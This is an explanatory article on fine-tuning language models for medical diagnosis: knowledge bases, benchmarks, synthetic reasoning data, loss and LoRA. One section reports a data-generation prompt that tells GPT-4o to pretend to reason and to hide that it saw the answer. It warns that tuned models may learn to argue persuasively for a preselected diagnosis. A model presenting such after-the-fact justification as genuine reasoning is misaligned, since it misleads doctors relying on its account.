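# Fine-tuning language models on medical knowledge bases for diagnosis: methods, evidence and risks

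## What does it mean to fine-tune a language model on medical knowledge?

Fine-tuning a language model on medical knowledge means training an existing model further on chosen medical material, such as textbooks, treatment guidelines or exam questions with their answers. Developers do this mostly in the hope that the model will answer clinical questions more accurately and, above all, name the right diagnosis more often.

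### Weights, prompts and tuning

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. After "fever, headache and a stiff", it gives "neck" a high probability and "table" a tiny one, and it can write a whole answer by adding one predicted piece after another. The predictions depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. A developer sets them by running the program over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusting the numbers so that the word that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. What the model has learned about meningitis is therefore spread across the weights, with no single entry that a doctor could check and correct. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* that the next-word design has another weakness, which is that such models often struggle to tell correlation from causation or to quantify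 clinical uncertainty, both of which diagnosis requires.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects, good or bad, carry over into every later answer. Better prompts and retrieval can also improve answers, but they leave the weights unchanged and help only with the question at hand. A prompt is the text the user types, and it may include a few solved cases or an instruction to write out reasoning steps before the answer. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages when a question comes in and adds them to the model's input.

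Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, divide the field by whether a method changes the model's weights. The methods that do include continued pretraining on plain medical text, supervised fine-tuning on questions with given answers, and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and makes the better ones more likely. Ren, Fan and colleagues judge that these methods usually fit a model well to medicine but require substantial computing and data. Training a medical model from scratch would require far more, so Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Application of large language models in medicine*, present tuning an existing general model, called the base model, as the alternative.

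### What a medical knowledge base holds

A knowledge base is a curated store of medical facts, including guidance on care. *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) uses as an example the entry on Hurler syndrome, an inherited storage disease, in Orphanet, a database of rare diseases. The entry recommends a transplant of blood-forming stem cells as the treatment of choice, because this can prolong survival, and lifelong doses of the enzyme laronidase to ease symptoms outside the nervous system.

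Textbooks give much longer explanations. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) converted 18 English textbooks into 231,581 paragraphs for *What Disease does this Patient Have?* One passage, from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, states that at least a third of men with a chlamydia infection of the urethra have no evident signs of inflammation there, though they generally have white blood cells in the urine.

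Question-and-answer collections are closer to the form needed for training. *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman, 2019) introduced the best-known one, MedQuAD, which has 47,457 pairs from 12 websites of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). For example, the question "What causes Acromegaly?" is paired with an explanation that the pituitary gland makes too much growth hormone, usually because of a benign tumour. Experts vouch for the web pages, but a program made the pairs, using hand-written rules to turn section titles into questions.

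Each row in a knowledge graph names two items and the relation between them, with hardly any prose. For example, a row on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, would link it to "palpitations" by the relation "disease–phenotype" (a phenotype is an observable sign). PrimeKG, a graph that Chandak and colleagues built from 20 sources, has 129,375 items and 4,050,249 such links, and covers 17,080 diseases. It also lists which drugs doctors use for a disease and which they must avoid.

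Curated medical sources can disagree on how to define a disease, vary in quality and contain errors. Chandak and colleagues found 192 subtypes of autism in one standard vocabulary, 37 in another and 6 in Orphanet, while clinicians have identified three. Two thirds of the MedQuAD pairs come from three parts of the MedlinePlus website. According to *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), these parts follow different editorial standards from the core NIH pages and vary considerably in clinical depth. In *HuaTuo*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) show a sample entry from the Chinese medical knowledge graph CMeKG that lists metformin, a diabetes drug, as an anti-tuberculosis drug too, with the antibiotic isoniazid among its ingredients. The entry seems to combine two medicines, and a model tuned on it would learn the mistake along with the correct information.

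### Diagnosis as a ranked list

A doctor making a diagnosis forms several hypotheses, gathers evidence to distinguish between them, and then checks that the findings fit together. The hypotheses, ranked by how well they explain the findings, are the differential diagnosis. Ma and colleagues group work on medical models by these stages of diagnosis.

Take a case from the exam questions of Jin and colleagues. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. He recently had unprotected sex on a trip abroad. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The right answer is chlamydia. Suppose that a model returns this list:

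1. Gonorrhoea
2. Chlamydia
3. *Mycoplasma genitalium* infection
4. Trichomoniasis
5. Bacterial bladder infection

The right diagnosis stands second, so the case counts as a miss for top-1 accuracy and as a hit for top-3. Over many cases the measure is a simple share:

top-k accuracy = cases with the right diagnosis among the first k ÷ all cases

If the model is tested on three more patients and ranks the correct diagnosis first for one, seventh for another and not at all for the third, its top-1 accuracy over all four patients is 25%, its top-3 accuracy is 50% and its top-10 accuracy is 75%. Top-k accuracy cannot fall as k increases, so a reported accuracy means little without the value of k.

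McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, tuned Google's PaLM 2 on medical questions, conversations and record summaries, then tested it on 302 difficult case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model listed the right diagnosis first in 29% of cases and among its ten suggestions in 59%. Clinicians working without aids included it among their ten in 34%. A year later, OpenAI's general-purpose o1-preview, with no medical tuning, listed the right diagnosis first in 52% of 143 cases from the same series and included it in its list in 78%, according to *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024).

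These figures are now out of date, and they do not allow a fair comparison even between the two models. The studies used different sets of cases. Another language model judged whether PaLM 2's suggestions matched the true diagnosis, whereas two physicians, who agreed with each other on 84% of cases, judged o1-preview's. In both studies, hospital doctors had already examined the patient and an editor had written up the findings, so the models gathered none of the evidence themselves.

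### The benchmarks and their scores

Most comparisons between models rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Three of them recur throughout this literature.

The English part of **MedQA**, compiled by Jin and colleagues, has 12,723 questions from real and mock versions of the US medical licensing exam, of which 1,273 form the test set. One question describes the man with painful urination and offers four options: the organisms that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis, and the immune disease lupus. A score of 69.1 means that a model answered about 880 of the 1,273 test questions correctly, while blind guessing would score about 25. Liu and colleagues give 87.0 as the score for human experts. A MedQA score is not a measure of diagnostic accuracy, because choosing from four options is easier than listing possible diagnoses without any options, and many of the questions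 concern treatments, tests or mechanisms. Some researchers, including Ren and colleagues, use a version with five options, which lowers the score expected from guessing and makes results a little harder to compare.

**MedMCQA** (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 questions, also with four options each, from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from practice tests for them. The questions average about 13 words, compared with more than 100 in MedQA, and tend to test recall. In a sample of the answers, drug names were the largest group, at 22%. The best candidates in these exams score about 90% on average.

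MedQA and MedMCQA are now much less useful for telling strong models apart. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models of all sizes and found mean scores of 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA. They argue that the older collections of medical exam questions are mostly saturated because frontier models (the strongest general-purpose models of the day) have largely mastered that kind of recall.

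**HealthBench** has no options to choose from. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, mostly with patients, to which the model writes a free reply. Clinicians wrote a checklist for these replies, with points for good content and deductions for harmful content, and a second language model marks each item as met or not. The Baichuan team, from the Chinese AI company of that name, uses the same kind of checklist in training, and the formula in *Baichuan-M3* (2026) shows how it becomes a number:

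score = (points for items met − sum of all negative points) ÷ sum of all points, ignoring signs

A checklist might give +10 for urging emergency care, +5 for asking about current medicines and −8 for recommending a dangerous dose. A reply that only urges emergency care scores (10 + 8) ÷ 23, or 0.78. A reply that does all three scores (7 + 8) ÷ 23, or 0.65. An empty reply still scores 8 ÷ 23, or 0.35, because it avoids the dangerous dose. The score measures points won, not the share of answers that were right. It also depends on which model grades the replies. Warner and colleagues replaced HealthBench's usual judge, GPT-4.1, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini, so their figures are not exactly comparable with those of other groups.

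### Why a hospital would want its own model

The first reason for a hospital to run a tuned model instead of paying for access to a frontier model is privacy. If the weights sit on the hospital's own server, a doctor can give the model a full patient record without sending it to an outside company. Small models make this practical. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an open medical model with about 4 billion weights. At one byte per weight, it takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. Warner and colleagues found that compressing models to 8 bits (one byte) per weight did little harm, while compressing them to 4 bits consistently lowered their scores.

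Saving money is a less certain reason to run a local model than it seems. A local model has no fee per question, but Warner and colleagues found that commercial frontier models generated as little as a fifth as much text to reach an answer. A hospital whose model generates more text needs more hardware and waits longer for answers.

Control over versions is a stronger argument for a hospital to keep the weights on its own disks. A company that hosts a model can replace it at any time, and a hospital that had tested the old version would have to repeat its tests. When Google updated its 4-billion-weight MedGemma from the first version to 1.5, the model's MedQA score rose from 64.4 to 69.1, but its score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, fell from 73.4 to 67.6. A hospital that keeps the weights decides when to accept a change like this.

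Fine-tuning can also adapt a model to a language and to local medical practice. Wang and colleagues tuned their model partly because general models then handled Chinese poorly. In *Baichuan-M2* (2025), medical experts compared a Chinese medical model with the general gpt-oss-120B on 57 complex hospital cases and preferred the Chinese model, partly because it followed Chinese guidelines more closely.

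The small MedGemma 1.5 scored lower on MedQA than some other models, with 69.1 compared with 85.3 for the older MedGemma with 27 billion weights and 95.1 for the general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro. Google offers MedGemma 1.5 as a base for developers and warns against using it without further clinical tuning.

### From HuaTuo to Baichuan-M3

Biomedical language models before 2023 were much smaller than today's. BioBERT had 110 million weights, and the best model of that generation answered 47% of MedMCQA correctly. In April 2023 Wang and colleagues released HuaTuo. They used OpenAI's models to turn entries from CMeKG into more than 8,000 question-answer pairs, then tuned Meta's 7-billion-weight LLaMA on them. Five annotators with medical backgrounds rated the usefulness of its answers at 2.12 on a scale from 1 to 3, against 1.21 for untuned LLaMA. A LLaMA tuned only on general instructions got 2.05,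 so most of the gain may have come from learning to answer questions at all. That September, in *Knowledge-tuning Large Language Models with Structured Medical Knowledge Bases* (2023), the same group trained a model on similar pairs and also taught it to query the knowledge base while answering. Google's Med-PaLM 2 was much larger, with 340 billion weights, and was tuned on 193,000 medical questions. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, within a point of the experts. GPT-4, with elaborate prompts and no medical tuning, soon reached 90.2% on the same test.

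Recent medical models do more than answer exam questions. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) introduced Google's family of open medical models, and version 1.5 can read CT and MRI scans as well as text. Baichuan-M3, released in February 2026, learned to interview simulated patients before making a diagnosis. The Baichuan team reports a score of 44.4 on the hard part of HealthBench, higher than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In wider tests that Warner and colleagues published that May, Baichuan-M3 came third on open-ended tasks, behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, and eighth on questions with a checkable answer.

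## How is a medical knowledge base turned into questions, answers and reasoning steps?

Supervised fine-tuning needs questions paired with the answers the model should learn to give, but knowledge base entries usually contain neither. Writing tens of thousands of these pairs by hand is too expensive, so developers generate them with a stronger general-purpose model, called the teacher model. In 2023 they mostly generated just questions and answers. Since the end of 2024 they have also generated the reasoning steps in between, which are much harder to check.

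### From an entry to a question and answer

The simplest method shows the teacher one entry and asks for one pair. In *Knowledge-tuning Large Language Models with Structured Medical Knowledge Bases*, Wang's group worked with entries in three parts, of which this is one:

- item: generalized anxiety disorder
- attribute: imaging
- content: electrocardiogram, electroencephalogram, echocardiogram, pulmonary function test

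The content lists recordings of the heart's and brain's electrical activity, a heart ultrasound and a breathing test. The group prompted ChatGPT to write a question that draws on this knowledge and then answer it. ChatGPT described a 20-year-old woman who has had headaches, chest tightness and a rapid heartbeat for more than six months, and asked whether she needs an electrocardiogram. It answered that the test can help doctors understand her symptoms but cannot diagnose the disorder, and that she should have it if her doctor thinks it necessary.

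The entry supplied only the disorder and the test. ChatGPT invented the patient and added the most useful fact in the answer, that an electrocardiogram cannot diagnose anxiety. That fact is correct, but it came from ChatGPT's weights, not the knowledge base. The same thing happened with an entry on scarring that narrows the stomach's outlet, which lists vomiting in the afternoon and at night, and abdominal pain at night and after meals. ChatGPT's answer added early fullness, a swollen abdomen and weight loss. The group judged the swelling and weight loss accurate, but warned that such additions are a pitfall of the method. Pairs made this way mix the teacher model's knowledge with the knowledge base's, and fine-tuning does not distinguish between the two.

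Wang and colleagues had used the same method to produce HuaTuo's question-answer pairs. In their sample pair, about a patient with migraine, the answer divides drug treatment into acute, preventive and mixed but names no drugs. It also recommends fewer late nights, no alcohol, acupuncture and massage. A model can learn a good deal about tone from such an answer, but little about treating migraine.

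These pairs also reverse the order of diagnosis, in which a doctor starts with the symptoms and has to identify the disease. Knowledge bases organize facts by disease, so the questions tend to name a disease and ask for its tests, treatments or symptoms.

For the knowledge-tuning data, ChatGPT checked its own question-answer pairs, and medical experts then inspected and corrected them, leaving 7,449. Training on the pairs alone barely changed how helpful the models' answers were. Two medical professionals rated answers to 200 test questions for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 3. Bloom, an open general model, scored 1.82 before tuning and 1.81 after, while a Chinese version of Alpaca went from 1.78 to 1.80. The scores rose to 2.41 and 2.25, respectively, only when the models were also trained to name the disease and attribute in a question, fetch the matching entry and answer from it. Bloom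 fetched the right entry for 71.4% of questions.

### Reasoning found by trial and error

Exam questions already run from findings to an answer, and they come with a solution. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, used them as raw material and asked the teacher only for the reasoning in between. (Despite the name, this is not the HuaTuo of Wang's group.)

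The researchers began with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from the training parts of MedQA and MedMCQA. They removed short questions and any that three small models all answered correctly, since those seemed to need little reasoning. GPT-4o then removed questions with more than one defensible answer and rewrote the rest without options, to make guessing harder. Of the 40,000 problems left, half were used for the reasoning data and half for a later stage of reinforcement learning.

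One problem describes a 51-year-old man with two months of worsening breathlessness, an irregular heartbeat and an enlarged heart that pumps weakly, and asks what caused the heart condition. The reference answer is chronic supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the heart's main pumping chambers. GPT-4o writes out its reasoning and an answer without seeing the reference answer. A separate GPT-4o request compares the two answers and returns "true" if they match or "false" if they don't. After a "false", GPT-4o tries again under one of four instructions picked at random: explore a new path, go back to an earlier step, verify the last step, or correct it. The attempt ends after three failed retries, and the program drops the question after three failed attempts.

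GPT-4o can therefore give up to twelve answers to one question. Some will be right by luck, and the reasoning behind them is added to the training data in the same way as sound reasoning.

For each solved question, GPT-4o then rewrites the whole search, including wrong turns, as one flowing text with words such as "hmm" and "wait". The self-doubt in these texts is partly staged, because the finished text reads as if the writer had noticed mistakes that the checker found. After a failure, the prompt for returning to an earlier step includes a claim that a person has reviewed the reasoning and found the conclusion false, and it instructs GPT-4o to make its own verification agree. A tuned model has no checker that knows the answer when it diagnoses a real patient.

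The format seems to help on exams. Chen and colleagues tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on several forms of the same material. The untuned model scored 58.7 on MedQA. It scored 60.0 after training on the original questions with only the correct option as the answer, 65.2 with short written answers and no reasoning, 66.6 with one straight run of reasoning, and 69.0 with the full search, including its wrong turns. Short written answers account for 6.5 of the 10.3 points gained, and the full search adds the other 3.8. On MedMCQA, the full search did worse than the straight run, with 57.9 against 59.2.

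### Reasoning drawn from a knowledge graph

GPT-4o had no outside source to consult in this procedure, and it made factual mistakes. *MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from the HuatuoGPT-o1 data. The question is which common treatment for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, has not been shown to work in research. The reference answer is inhaled nitric oxide. GPT-4o's reasoning chose early steroids instead, which contradicts a 2024 American Thoracic Society guideline.

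Wu and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by giving GPT-4o a path through PrimeKG, the knowledge graph of Chandak and colleagues, to write from. Their worked case is a patient who has difficulty walking, a broad-based gait (feet set wide apart) and swelling of both optic discs, the points where the optic nerves enter the eyes. The right answer is medulloblastoma, a fast-growing brain tumour seen mostly in children. The method has six steps:

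1. GPT-4o picks out the medical terms in the question and in the answer. Here it finds the three signs and the tumour.
2. A program matches each term to an item in the graph. It turns the term and the names of the items into lists of numbers and ranks the items by cosine similarity, on which 1 is a perfect match. An identical name wins outright, as it does for "difficulty walking" and "broad-based gait". Failing that, the program takes the most similar item if its score is above 0.85. If no item passes, GPT-4o chooses from the top of the ranking. "Bilateral optic disc swelling" has no identical item and becomes "abnormality of the optic disc".
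3. For each sign, the program finds the shortest paths to the answer, meaning those with the fewest links. One path runs: difficulty walking → ataxia → medulloblastoma. Ataxia is a loss of coordination.
4. Many paths can tie for shortest, so GPT-4o keeps up to three for each pair of terms, choosing those most relevant to the question. Three signs and one answer leave at most nine paths.
5. GPT-4o receives the question, the answer and the remaining paths, and writes the reasoning steps.
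6. In a new request, GPT-4o answers the question using only that reasoning. If the answer is wrong, the program discards the example.

Anyone can check a path's link between a sign and a disease in PrimeKG, but the paths lose detail. Swelling of both optic discs suggests raised pressure inside the skull, which a tumour can cause, whereas "abnormality of the optic disc" covers many other findings. The search also looks only for paths that end at the right answer. Ataxia has many causes, including strokes and alcohol, and nothing on the path gives a reason to prefer the tumour. GPT-4o still has to rely on what it learned in training to weigh one disease against another, which is the core of a differential diagnosis.

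Wu and colleagues started with 55,071 question-answer pairs from seven collections, of which 45,725 yielded reasoning. Some of the rest had no usable terms, for example because the answer was just a number. The final filter kept 32,682 examples. It passed 94% of those from MedQA but only 51% of those from PubMedQA and 43% of those from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many fields. The data set therefore leans towards questions that GPT-4o could already handle. The work cost about $3,600 in OpenAI fees, or about 11 cents per example kept.

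To test the result, they tuned Llama 3.1 8B once on the HuatuoGPT-o1 reasoning data and once on their own. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Untuned | HuatuoGPT-o1 data | MedReason data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7 | 70.2 | 68.4 |
| MedMCQA | 56.0 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 76.1 | 77.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 58.2 | 59.9 | 63.1 |
| MedBullets, four options | 48.7 | 53.3 | 57.5 |
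| MedBullets, five options | 42.5 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| MedXpert | 13.2 | 17.3 | 16.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (medical) | 13.6 | 14.6 | 16.5 |
| Average | 45.8 | 49.9 | 51.2 |

Both data sets clearly help, but the evidence that the graph helps is weaker. The two averages are 1.3 points apart, and the HuatuoGPT-o1 data did better on MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpert. The MedReason set is also larger, with about 33,000 examples against 20,000, and about a third of it comes from PubMedQA's training questions, which the HuatuoGPT-o1 set lacks. On Humanity's Last Exam, Wu and colleagues trained on 57 questions and tested on the remaining hundred or so, so a gain of 2.9 points is about three questions. Their paper also reports two different scores for untuned Llama on four-option MedBullets, 48.7 in one comparison and 43.2 in another, and that difference is about four times the gap between the two averages.

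With a second base model, Mistral 7B, the average was 36.1 untuned, 42.1 after training on the HuatuoGPT-o1 data and 44.7 after training on MedReason's, a larger lead for MedReason. A fair test of the graph would have GPT-4o write reasoning for the same questions without the paths, but in testing the components, Wu and colleagues removed only the final filter. Training on all the generated reasoning gave an average of 53.9 over six benchmarks, while training on only the reasoning that passed the filter gave 55.0, despite using 13,000 fewer examples.

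### Many candidates, sorted and repaired

*ReasonMed* (Sun, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used no graph and instead generated reasoning on a large scale. It took 194,925 questions, 94% of them from MedMCQA, and had three models each write three chains of reasoning per question, without access to the correct answer at this stage. Two were general models and the third was the larger version of HuatuoGPT-o1. This produced about 1.75 million candidates.

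Qwen2.5-72B, a general model from Alibaba, then checked each candidate with the right answer supplied. It assessed whether the reasoning identified the key clinical facts, considered every option, led logically to the answer and avoided factual errors, and it briefly explained each rejection. One explanation cited mistakes about how the hormone vasopressin affects the breakdown of stored sugar. About 1.29 million candidates passed.

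The number of failures out of nine served as a measure of difficulty:

- With up to four failures, a ranking model picked the two best candidates, and these went into the data set unchanged.
- With five to seven failures, the smaller GPT-4o-mini rewrote the two best, using the checker's explanations as a list of things to fix.
- With eight or nine failures, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 wrote the reasoning afresh.

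ReasonMed contains 370,000 examples, each with long reasoning and a short summary. Its checker read the reasoning steps as well as the final answer, so the check was more thorough than the one used for the HuatuoGPT-o1 data. But it was not fully independent, because the checker, Qwen2.5-72B, was also one of the three models that wrote the examples, and it did the ranking too. GPT-4o then scored samples out of 10, giving ReasonMed 8.45 and the HuatuoGPT-o1 data 8.03. The repaired examples scored 8.17, up from 7.37 before repair. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they relied entirely on language models for filtering and scoring, and that such models may share systematic errors.

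After tuning on the data, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.6% over all the test questions, against 65.5% for HuatuoGPT-o1 with 8 billion weights. The main comparison leaves out the untuned Qwen2.5-7B, so it doesn't show how much tuning helped. A model tuned only on the short summaries scored 67.0%, so the long reasoning added 2.6 points, but it also made answers about three times as long.

### Choosing a third of MedQuAD

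A developer with too many pairs can also keep only the most useful ones. MedQuAD could clearly be trimmed. The full collection has 47,457 pairs, but *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) used a copy with 16,412 records and only 14,984 distinct questions.

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, rate a pair by how much it helps a model with other questions when the model sees it as a worked example. Their yardstick is perplexity, a number that is low when the model gives high probability to the words of a text. They first define how hard an answer is for the model:

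difficulty = perplexity of the answer after the question ÷ perplexity of the answer alone

Suppose that an answer has a perplexity of 12 alone and 6 after its question. Its difficulty is 0.5. If the model first sees a candidate pair, and the perplexity falls to 4.8, the difficulty drops to 0.4, and the candidate has earned 0.1. Han and Huang repeat this for a varied group of hard questions on related subjects, and average the results with a weight:

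score = average of [(1 − similarity) ÷ 2 × drop in difficulty]

Help is weighted more heavily when the question is less like the candidate. With a similarity of 0.6, the 0.1 in the example counts as 0.02. The program then goes down the ranking and skips any pair too similar to one it has already selected.

They kept 30% of their MedQuAD training data in this way and compared it with a random 30% and with the full set. The figures are again percentages of correct answers, and MMLU-med is the medical part of a general exam benchmark:

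| Base model and benchmark | Full set | Random 30% | Selected 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 44.2 | 29.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedMCQA | 40.5 | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-med | 71.3 | 45.7 | 65.3 |
| Mistral 7B, MedQA | 34.3 | 37.0 | 39.5 |
| Mistral 7B, MedMCQA | 36.6 | 33.1 | 37.1 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU-med | 51.7 | 36.0 | 50.0 |

Models tuned on the selected pairs beat those tuned on random pairs in every comparison, mostly by a wide margin. Against models tuned on the full set, they won three comparisons and lost three, so the method saves training time more reliably than it raises accuracy. Han and Huang give no scores for the untuned models, so the table doesn't show whether tuning helped. Chen and colleagues found that the untuned chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.7 on MedQA, well above every MedQA score in the table. Tuning on MedQuAD's encyclopedia-style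 answers may have made Llama worse at exam questions, but the two groups may also have started from different versions of the model and tested them differently.

### Does the reasoning derive the answer or justify it?

The data sets differ in what the teacher knew when it wrote, and in who or what checked the result:

| Source | Examples | Did the teacher see the right answer? | Check on each example |
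|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowledge-tuning Large Language Models with Structured Medical Knowledge Bases* | 7,449 pairs, no reasoning | It saw the entry | ChatGPT, then medical experts |
| Chen and colleagues | 20,000 | No, but it learned when it was wrong | GPT-4o compared final answers |
| Wu and colleagues | 32,682 | Yes | GPT-4o had to reach the answer from the reasoning |
| Sun and colleagues | 370,000 | Not at first, but yes for repairs | Qwen2.5-72B judged the reasoning with the answer in view |

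A model that is given the answer before it writes the reasoning can select the findings that fit and leave out those that don't. The MedReason prompt encourages this by telling GPT-4o to "pretend to generate multiple plausible reasoning paths" and never to mention that it had the answer. It also tells GPT-4o not to assume that the answer is correct and to point out any contradiction. A model trained on thousands of such texts may learn to argue fluently for a diagnosis it has already chosen, and a doctor reading the argument would have no warning of this. Benchmarks don't measure how serious this problem is because they score only the answer. Models trained on the HuatuoGPT-o1 data, whose teacher model did not see the answer, scored higher on MedQA but lower on average than models trained on the MedReason data.

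Filtering on final answers does not address the problem, since it does not check the individual steps. MedReason's filter may be even weaker, because each reasoning text ends with a written conclusion that GPT-4o can just copy if it is left in the text.

Wu and colleagues present one case as a success, although the model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. A 32-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes has high blood sugar despite taking metformin. She feels full early and vomits food hours after eating it, which suggests that her stomach empties too slowly. Asked which drug to change or add, a model tuned on the MedReason data correctly chose to add dapagliflozin, but it put the drug in the wrong class. It also described semaglutide as blocking a hormone receptor that semaglutide activates, and cited cholesterol levels that the case does not mention. It blamed the vomiting on high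 blood sugar and suggested adding semaglutide as well, which slows the stomach further. HuatuoGPT-o1 recognised the slow stomach and classed dapagliflozin correctly, but chose the wrong drug, acarbose. These are outputs of tuned models, not training examples, but a filter that checked only final answers would keep the first and discard the second.

Checking the answers also doesn't reveal overlap between training and test questions. Chen and colleagues removed any training text that shared 64 consecutive characters with a test question. *An Empirical Study of Development-Tuned Representation Sensitivity for Medical QA Data Selection* (2026) looked for repeated questions in MedExpQA, a set of medical questions with explanations. Only four of the 125 test questions also appeared in the pool of training material, but each of the 36 training selections included at least one of them. The same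 check was not possible for the material Google used to train MedGemma, because Google has not released a list of it.

Doctors have reviewed little of the reasoning. Wu and colleagues showed experts from seven specialties unlabelled pairs of explanations, one from MedReason and one from the HuatuoGPT-o1 data, for more than 25 questions per specialty. The experts chose the one that was more accurate and easier to understand, or skipped the pair if neither was better. They favoured MedReason in every specialty, with 100% of the choices in gastroenterology and over 80% in dermatology and oncology. This is good evidence that MedReason's explanations are better to read than HuatuoGPT-o1's, but it doesn't measure how many are wrong, since an expert can prefer the better of two flawed texts. The experts also judged accuracy and clarity together, so some of the preference may come from MedReason's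 numbered steps, which are easier to follow than a monologue full of "hmm" and "wait".

Chen and colleagues manually checked 200 of GPT-4o's verdicts from the stage that produced the reasoning data and found 96.5% of them correct. This check measured how well GPT-4o compares two final answers. Sun and colleagues used no doctors. Only the knowledge-tuning group had experts review and correct its data set, which contains no reasoning steps. The three groups that produced reasoning steps do not report what share of them a doctor would mark as false.

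## How is the model trained on this material?

Supervised fine-tuning continues the kind of training that produced the base model. It again adjusts the weights to make a given text more probable, but the text is now a prepared answer to a question.

### The loss for a three-token answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training tries to lower a number called the loss, which is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

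loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token)]

Each p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, given the question and the correct tokens before it. In the earlier example, the man with painful urination has chlamydia. Suppose the word splits into "chl", "amyd" and "ia", and the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. Their natural logarithms are −1.61, −0.11 and −0.05, so the loss is 1.77. Nearly all of it comes from "chl", where the model has to choose between chlamydia and other diseases, because the other two tokens only finish the spelling. If training raises the first probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.85. It would be 0 if the model were certain of all three tokens.

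The program calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Programs usually average the loss over a batch of examples before each step. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch. Chen and colleagues trained HuatuoGPT-o1 on 20,000 reasoning examples for three epochs in batches of 128, or only about 470 updates, at a learning rate of 0.000005.

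When the target text includes reasoning steps, the loss covers those tokens too. Chen and colleagues' model wrote an average of 82 tokens per question after training on short written answers, and 712 after training on the full search, including its wrong turns. If the diagnosis takes up three of those 712 tokens, it contributes 0.4% of the terms in the loss. The diagnosis is also easy to predict, because the reasoning has usually named the disease already. Most of the learning therefore has to come from the reasoning, where the loss gives false steps the same weight as true ones. During training, the model always continues a prepared text, but with a real case it continues its own, so an early mistake can carry through to the diagnosis.

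### LoRA

Full tuning adjusts every weight, and the program has to keep extra numbers in memory for each one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method. A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

new matrix = W + B × A

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 131,072 weights, 0.8% as many as W. The product B × A has the same dimensions as W, but it can only combine 16 basic patterns of change. Hu and colleagues assumed that adapting a trained model to a new task needs few such patterns. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins.

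For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the trained matrices, A and B, took up 35 megabytes. After training, a developer can permanently add B × A to the original weights, W, so the tuned model answers as fast as the original. A hospital could also keep one base model and swap in a small file of trained matrices for each task.

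Kang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Medical Document Analysis*, used LoRA at rank 4 to tune Llama 3.1 8B for differential diagnosis on a single graphics processor (GPU). Their data set has about 1.3 million synthetic patients with 49 possible conditions. Each epoch took 108 hours, and they ran one to predict the patient's condition and two to predict the full differential. They gave the model an output for each condition instead of training it to write text, and counted every condition that scored above 0.5 as part of the differential. The differential included the true condition for 99.94% of test patients. An older method had already reached 99.30%, and a real clinic sees far more than 49 conditions, so the result mainly shows that one GPU can handle the training.

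### When to train all the weights

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge LoRA can add. In *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which covers industrial technical reports, LoRA brought no significant change, while full tuning raised accuracy from 28.5% to 42%. Similarly, in the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), LoRA easily taught an 8-billion-weight model the format of a dialogue but little about the fictional worlds. A higher learning rate added more knowledge, but the model then overfitted (fitted its training examples too closely), and the developers chose full tuning.

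*LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, suggests that the amount of data mainly determines whether LoRA matches full tuning. LoRA matched full tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning, but fell behind when the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full tuning. LoRA also did clearly worse when applied only to the attention matrices, which relate each token to earlier ones. Hu and colleagues and Kang and colleagues both applied it this way. Some reports that LoRA cannot teach facts may therefore reflect poor settings, although KuaiRP's developers did try a higher learning rate.

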